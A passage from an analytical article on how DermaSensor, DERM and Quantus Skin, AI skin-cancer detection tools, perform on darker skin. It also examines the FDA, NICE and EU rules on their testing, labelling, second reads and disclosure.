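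The company has not tested DermaSensor on palms, soles or the skin under the nails, so doctors should not use it there. The restriction is sensible, but it excludes the most common sites of melanoma in Black patients. The device is also not meant for lesions that look like rare cancers, and rare cancers made up two thirds of the dark-skin cancers in the Stanford collection.

As a condition of authorization, the FDA required the company to test the device further in groups that represent the US population, including groups that had few melanomas in the earlier studies. The Hospitalist covered the agency's statement. No results from that testing appear to have been published by late 2026, nearly three years after the device became available to doctors.

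The device's effect also depends on how doctors respond to it. In two studies, primary care doctors' sensitivity rose from 82.0 to 91.4 percent when they saw the device's result, and from 80.5 to 86.3 percent for pigmented lesions. These gains are smaller than the device's own sensitivity would suggest, presumably because doctors sometimes overruled a correct warning. If they overrule correct warnings more often on darker skin, as the label's advice might encourage, the gap between skin tones would be wider in practice than for the device alone.

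### The FDA's 2026 order

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, the most demanding review. Most class II devices need only clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market and meets rules called special controls.

In March 2026 the FDA moved a group of devices for dermatologists from class III to class II. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, took effect on April 24. It is based on MelaFind, approved in 2011, which photographs lesions at several wavelengths, and Nevisense, approved in 2017, which measures how skin resists a weak electric current. The order does not cover DermaSensor because its users are not skin cancer specialists.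 DermaSensor was already in class II under a separate rule.

An advisory panel had discussed the change in July 2022, and most of its members thought there was too little information to write adequate special controls. They wanted to know more about how the devices performed in ordinary clinics, and several opposed the move altogether. The panel listed bias in different populations among the risks. It advised companies to study every skin type, but accepted that some of the data on groups in which skin cancer is rare could be collected after a product was on sale.

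The FDA went ahead, arguing that the two approved devices, the published literature and its own databases of malfunctions and recalls provided enough information. In response to the panel, it added several controls, four of which concern skin tone.

The FDA requires companies to test their devices on people who vary in age, body site and Fitzpatrick skin type, and to analyze accuracy in each relevant subgroup. This goes further than the CLEAR Derm checklist, which lets developers explain why they have no such data. But the FDA set no minimum number of cancers for each skin type, so a company could comply with an analysis too small to detect a large gap in accuracy. Companies must also use lesions that dermatologists would choose to test. This matches how doctors would use the device, but it leaves out any cancers that dermatologists overlook on dark skin.

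Labels must describe the patients whose data the company used to develop the algorithm, give the device's performance in each clinically relevant subgroup, and name any groups for whom it may not work as expected. A doctor could then see a table like DermaSensor's before buying a device.

A device must catch at least 90 percent of lesions that are likely to spread, such as melanomas, unless the company can give a clinical reason for a lower figure. But the 90 percent applies to all patients together. A device tested on 190 melanomas on lighter skin and 10 on darker skin could catch 176 of the first group and only 4 of the second and still reach 90 percent. The label would have to disclose the 4 out of 10, and the FDA could object to that result, but the 90 percent requirement alone would not block the sale.

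Companies must collect data after a device goes on sale unless the FDA decides the earlier evidence is enough. The agency says this is partly to check that devices are safe and effective for groups who rarely get skin cancer. Its suggested timetable gives a company about 90 days from clearance to settle a study plan, 36 months to enroll all the patients and three months after the last follow-up to report. Doctors could therefore use a device on darker-skinned patients for three and a half years before the company had to report final results.

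The order may also slow efforts to improve accuracy on dark skin. The FDA expects a company to seek a new clearance if it expands its training data or changes its threshold, which are the two most obvious ways to improve that accuracy. A company can avoid this by having the FDA approve a plan for such changes in advance. One that expects to add images of darker skin later would be wise to get a plan approved from the start.

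The panel was right that there was little evidence from ordinary clinics, and the move to class II will probably bring more products to market with less scrutiny of each. But for patients with darker skin, the class of a device matters less than the specific rules on testing and disclosure. Those rules are weakest on the number of cancers studied. The FDA could fix this by setting a minimum number of cancers for each group of skin types, counted across the studies done before and after clearance.

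### DERM in England

DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, does a different job. English general practitioners refer patients with suspected skin cancer to an urgent pathway, which should give them an answer within 28 days. According to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, more than 650,000 people entered the pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them waited longer than 28 days. About 6 percent of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer.

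At a clinic that uses DERM, a staff member photographs the lesion with a phone and a dermoscopic lens. If DERM classifies the lesion as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to watch it and come back if it changes. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the case remotely. DERM can clear a lesion without any clinician looking at the images, which gives it a much larger role in the decision than DermaSensor has.

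The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service (NHS) on which treatments and technologies to use. In its August 2024 draft guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (NICE, 2024), it called for more research before the NHS used DERM outside studies. NICE noted that people with black or brown skin accounted for about 3 percent of the data. After an appeal, a panel decided that the committee had not followed NICE's rules for early assessments, which weigh the likely benefits of using a product while research continues. The final guidance, published under the same title on May 1 (NICE, 2025), lets the NHS use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. During that time, NICE requires a healthcare professional to review the results of people with black or brown skin.

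The overall evidence for DERM is fairly strong. In NHS services that used it, it caught 97 percent of cancers and 95 percent of melanomas, based on 27,747 lesions with known outcomes. In one study it caught 94 percent of cancers, compared with 97 percent for dermatologists reading photographs. In another it caught 96 percent, compared with 94 percent for dermatologists seeing patients in person. These differences could easily be due to chance. However, the first study reported that 1 percent of its participants had black skin, and the second reported no participants with black skin.

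The claim that DERM works equally well on darker skin comes from the company's more recent data, in which it missed no cancers in people with skin types V and VI. NHS England describes its performance in these patients as "similar to the broader population." The results so far fit that description, but a perfect record on few cancers is weak evidence. If 3 percent of the 27,747 lesions came from people with black or brown skin, that would be about 830 lesions. About 50 of them would be cancers at the usual rate of 6 percent, but the real number is probably much lower because skin cancer is rarer in these patients. If there were ten and DERM detected them all, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 72 percent. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) rates the evidence on darker skin as "limited."

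NICE updated the guidance and the plan in March 2026. It downgraded the comparison between DERM and dermatologists reading photographs from essential to supporting evidence, but it kept accuracy on black or brown skin as essential, so the committee can't recommend routine use without it. NICE also specified that black or brown skin means types V and VI. This makes the requirement clearer but leaves out people with type IV skin, who include many South Asian patients and whom the FDA's caution for DermaSensor covers. A type V patient recorded as type IV would also miss the extra review, and in the 2025 comparison of skin tone scales, people labeling images agreed with a dermatologist least often on type IV.

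Three years may not yield enough cancers in Black and Asian people to detect a ten-point gap, which would take about 250. Stakeholders told NICE that these groups account for fewer than 0.5 percent of UK skin cancer diagnoses. If the urgent pathway finds about 40,000 cancers a year, fewer than 200 would be in these groups. About a quarter of lesions are unsuitable for DERM, for instance because hair covers them or they are on the palms or soles. If DERM assessed a quarter of the country's urgent patients, it would therefore assess fewer than 40 of these cancers a year, or about 110 in three years.

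The company may not reach even that number. On its page *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care*, Skin Analytics notes that only the company must generate evidence and that hospitals need not take part. A large hospital in an area with many Black patients could therefore use DERM without contributing any evidence. NICE could ask the company to recruit such hospitals first. The evidence plan already suggests choosing varied sites, but it sets no target.

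### The second read as a safeguard

A second read can only increase the number of cancers found, because the clinician looks again at patients whom DERM would discharge. NICE's outside assessors estimated that if DERM alone catches 95 percent of cancers, a second read would raise this to about 98 percent, so the clinician would catch about three of every five cancers that DERM misses. The table applies the same proportion to darker skin, where DERM's true sensitivity is uncertain, with an assumed 200 cancers a year, all assessed by DERM.

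| DERM alone | With a second read | Extra cancers found per 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 6 |
| 85% | 94% | 18 |
| 75% | 90% | 30 |

The second read does little if DERM is as accurate as the company claims, but it prevents most of the harm if DERM is less accurate. The three-in-five figure may be too high for patients with darker skin, though, because dermatologists working from photographs also miss more cancers on darker skin. Clinicians may also look less carefully at a lesion if they know the software has cleared it. NICE suggests that the company track how often clinicians disagree with DERM, and a fall in that rate could be an early sign of this problem.

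The extra safety means more time and appointments for patients. At two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40 to 50 percent of the discharges that DERM proposed. At that rate, of 100 patients with type V or VI skin whom DERM would have discharged, 40 to 50 would stay on the urgent pathway, and very few of them would have cancer. Some would have biopsies they didn't need, and people with darker skin are more prone to raised scars and lasting dark marks. Patients with lighter skin at the same clinic could go home sooner.

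When NICE still planned to restrict DERM to research, it reasoned in its equality assessment that access would not become harder for any particular group, because the technology would not be in general use. Under the final guidance, patients with different skin colors can get different services. I don't think this makes the policy unfair, because the evidence on DERM differs between the two groups and the difference in service is an extra review by a human expert, which many patients say they would prefer. The policy would be harder to defend if patients had to queue for that review.

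They probably don't need to. Skin Analytics says that its system can automatically send these patients' images to a clinician and that these patients make up about 2 to 4 percent of the total. It charges £17 for a review by its own dermatologists, so a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals a year would pay roughly £3,400 to £6,800. The company estimates that second reads for everyone at such a hospital would cost about £60,000 and take 900 dermatologist appointments. That is a serious argument against reviewing every patient, but not against reviewing this small group. The company notes that NICE's recommendations are guidance and that hospitals can decide how to apply them locally, so hospitals can choose whether to review these patients' images.

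DERM and the second read cover only patients whom a general practitioner has referred urgently. Skin Analytics told NICE that a third of high-risk skin cancers end up on routine pathways, where people may wait up to a year, and that Black and Asian patients are more likely to be among them. The company has an interest in saying so because it would like to sell DERM for use in primary care. The point is still fair, since the software's accuracy on the urgent pathway makes no difference to a Black patient whose melanoma was sent to the routine queue.

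### Quantus Skin and European law

In 2025 the Spanish investigative newsroom Civio reported on Quantus Skin, a program that the Basque Country's public health service had contracted to use. By Civio's account, the program had missed about one melanoma in three in a published study, and its developer had trained it on images of White patients. A sensitivity of around 70 percent would be far below the FDA's new floor and DERM's results in England, and would endanger patients of every skin tone. Because the training data lacked darker skin, the program's accuracy on it is unknown and could well be lower still.

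The European Union regulates skin cancer screening software mainly through its 2017 Medical Device Regulation. A program's class depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. For all but the lowest class, an independent organization called a notified body must check the evidence. DERM is in class III, the highest. The regulation requires clinical evidence that a device works in its intended patients, but it doesn't mention skin tone. DERM obtained its class III certificate even though its published studies included almost no Black participants.

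The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes medical software as high-risk if it must be assessed by a notified body, and requires its training and testing data to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom doctors will use it. Developers must look for biases in their data and try to correct them, and their instructions must describe the system's performance for specific groups where appropriate. The Act originally gave makers of medical devices until August 2027 to comply, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing up to another year.

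"Sufficiently representative" could mean that the data should mirror local patients, or that it should include enough cases from each group to show that the system works for that group. Under the first reading, a developer in a region with few Black residents could comply with hardly any images of dark skin. The second is better for patients, but nearly every current product would fail it. European regulators could adopt the second reading without making compliance impossible if they let developers pool cases across countries and state which groups still have too few.

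### Phone apps and chatbots

These rules do little for people who photograph a mole at home. When the FDA issued its 2026 order, it had not authorized any phone or web app that gives ordinary users diagnostic information about skin lesions, so an app that tells Americans whether a mole looks cancerous is operating without authorization. None of the ten apps in the study published on December 1, 2026, met the benchmarks for accuracy.

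Some products fall outside the rules because of how their makers describe them. Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. An app that only stores dated photographs of moles, so that users can show a doctor any changes, does not clearly meet that definition. Neither does a general chatbot, whose maker can say it offers information rather than diagnosis, even if thousands of people upload pictures of moles to it. When such products fall outside the rules, no one is legally responsible for their accuracy on dark skin.

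Consumer apps may also widen the gap by suiting some people better than others. In NICE's *Patient organisation comments*, one organization said that skin-checking technologies, including the app SkinVision, might particularly benefit people with white skin and those who burn easily. These people are at the highest risk, so this is not in itself a criticism. But an app that suits them best will do little for someone with a melanoma on the sole of the foot.

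### Labels, limits, disclosure and withdrawal

A warning label is the easiest response to a tool that may be less accurate on darker skin. It keeps the product available and gives doctors a reason to be careful, but it can leave them without a good alternative. DermaSensor's label tells doctors to rely mainly on their own judgment for pigmented lesions on skin types IV to VI, but primary care doctors caught fewer cancers than the device did in the main study, and many say they lack training in diagnosing darker skin. A better label would have doctors act on an "Investigate Further" result for every patient, but not take reassurance from a "Monitor" result for a patient with darker skin. Used this way, the device could only increase the number of cancers a doctor finds, though it would also lead to more referrals for harmless lesions.

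Regulators have good reason to bar a device from body sites or groups for which there is no evidence, as the FDA did with palms and soles. Banning a tool for everyone with darker skin would usually be a mistake, because it would deny them any benefit and stop the collection of data that could justify lifting the ban. England lets the software assess these patients but has a clinician check any decision to discharge them. This is the best of the restrictions now in use, provided that enough clinicians are available. In a place with no dermatologists, the same rule would amount to a ban.

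Patients rarely hear about any of this. The FDA's new labels are for doctors, and because these devices are available only on prescription, companies don't have to provide instructions for the public. In England, NICE says that patients must give informed consent before a clinic uses AI in their care, and NHS England has written a template consent form and leaflets. A useful disclosure would be specific, such as "This program has been tested on few people with skin like yours, so a clinician will also look at your pictures." A patient who reads that and goes home with a benign result has more reason to return if the lesion changes. But disclosure can shift responsibility from the company to a worried patient who has no real alternative, so it should accompany a safeguard and not replace one.

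Withdrawal is the right response when a tool does worse than the care it replaces for any group the company markets it to. Consumer apps that miss most melanomas are the clearest candidates, because falsely reassured users may not see a doctor. The decision is harder for tools used in clinics, because withdrawing a flawed one could leave patients with a longer wait or a less accurate doctor. NICE has said that it may withdraw its guidance on DERM if the company collects data too slowly or the data seem unlikely to settle the open questions. It has not said what sensitivity on type V and VI skin would be too low. Setting that figure now, before anyone knows the results, would make it much harder for the company or the health service to explain away a bad result.
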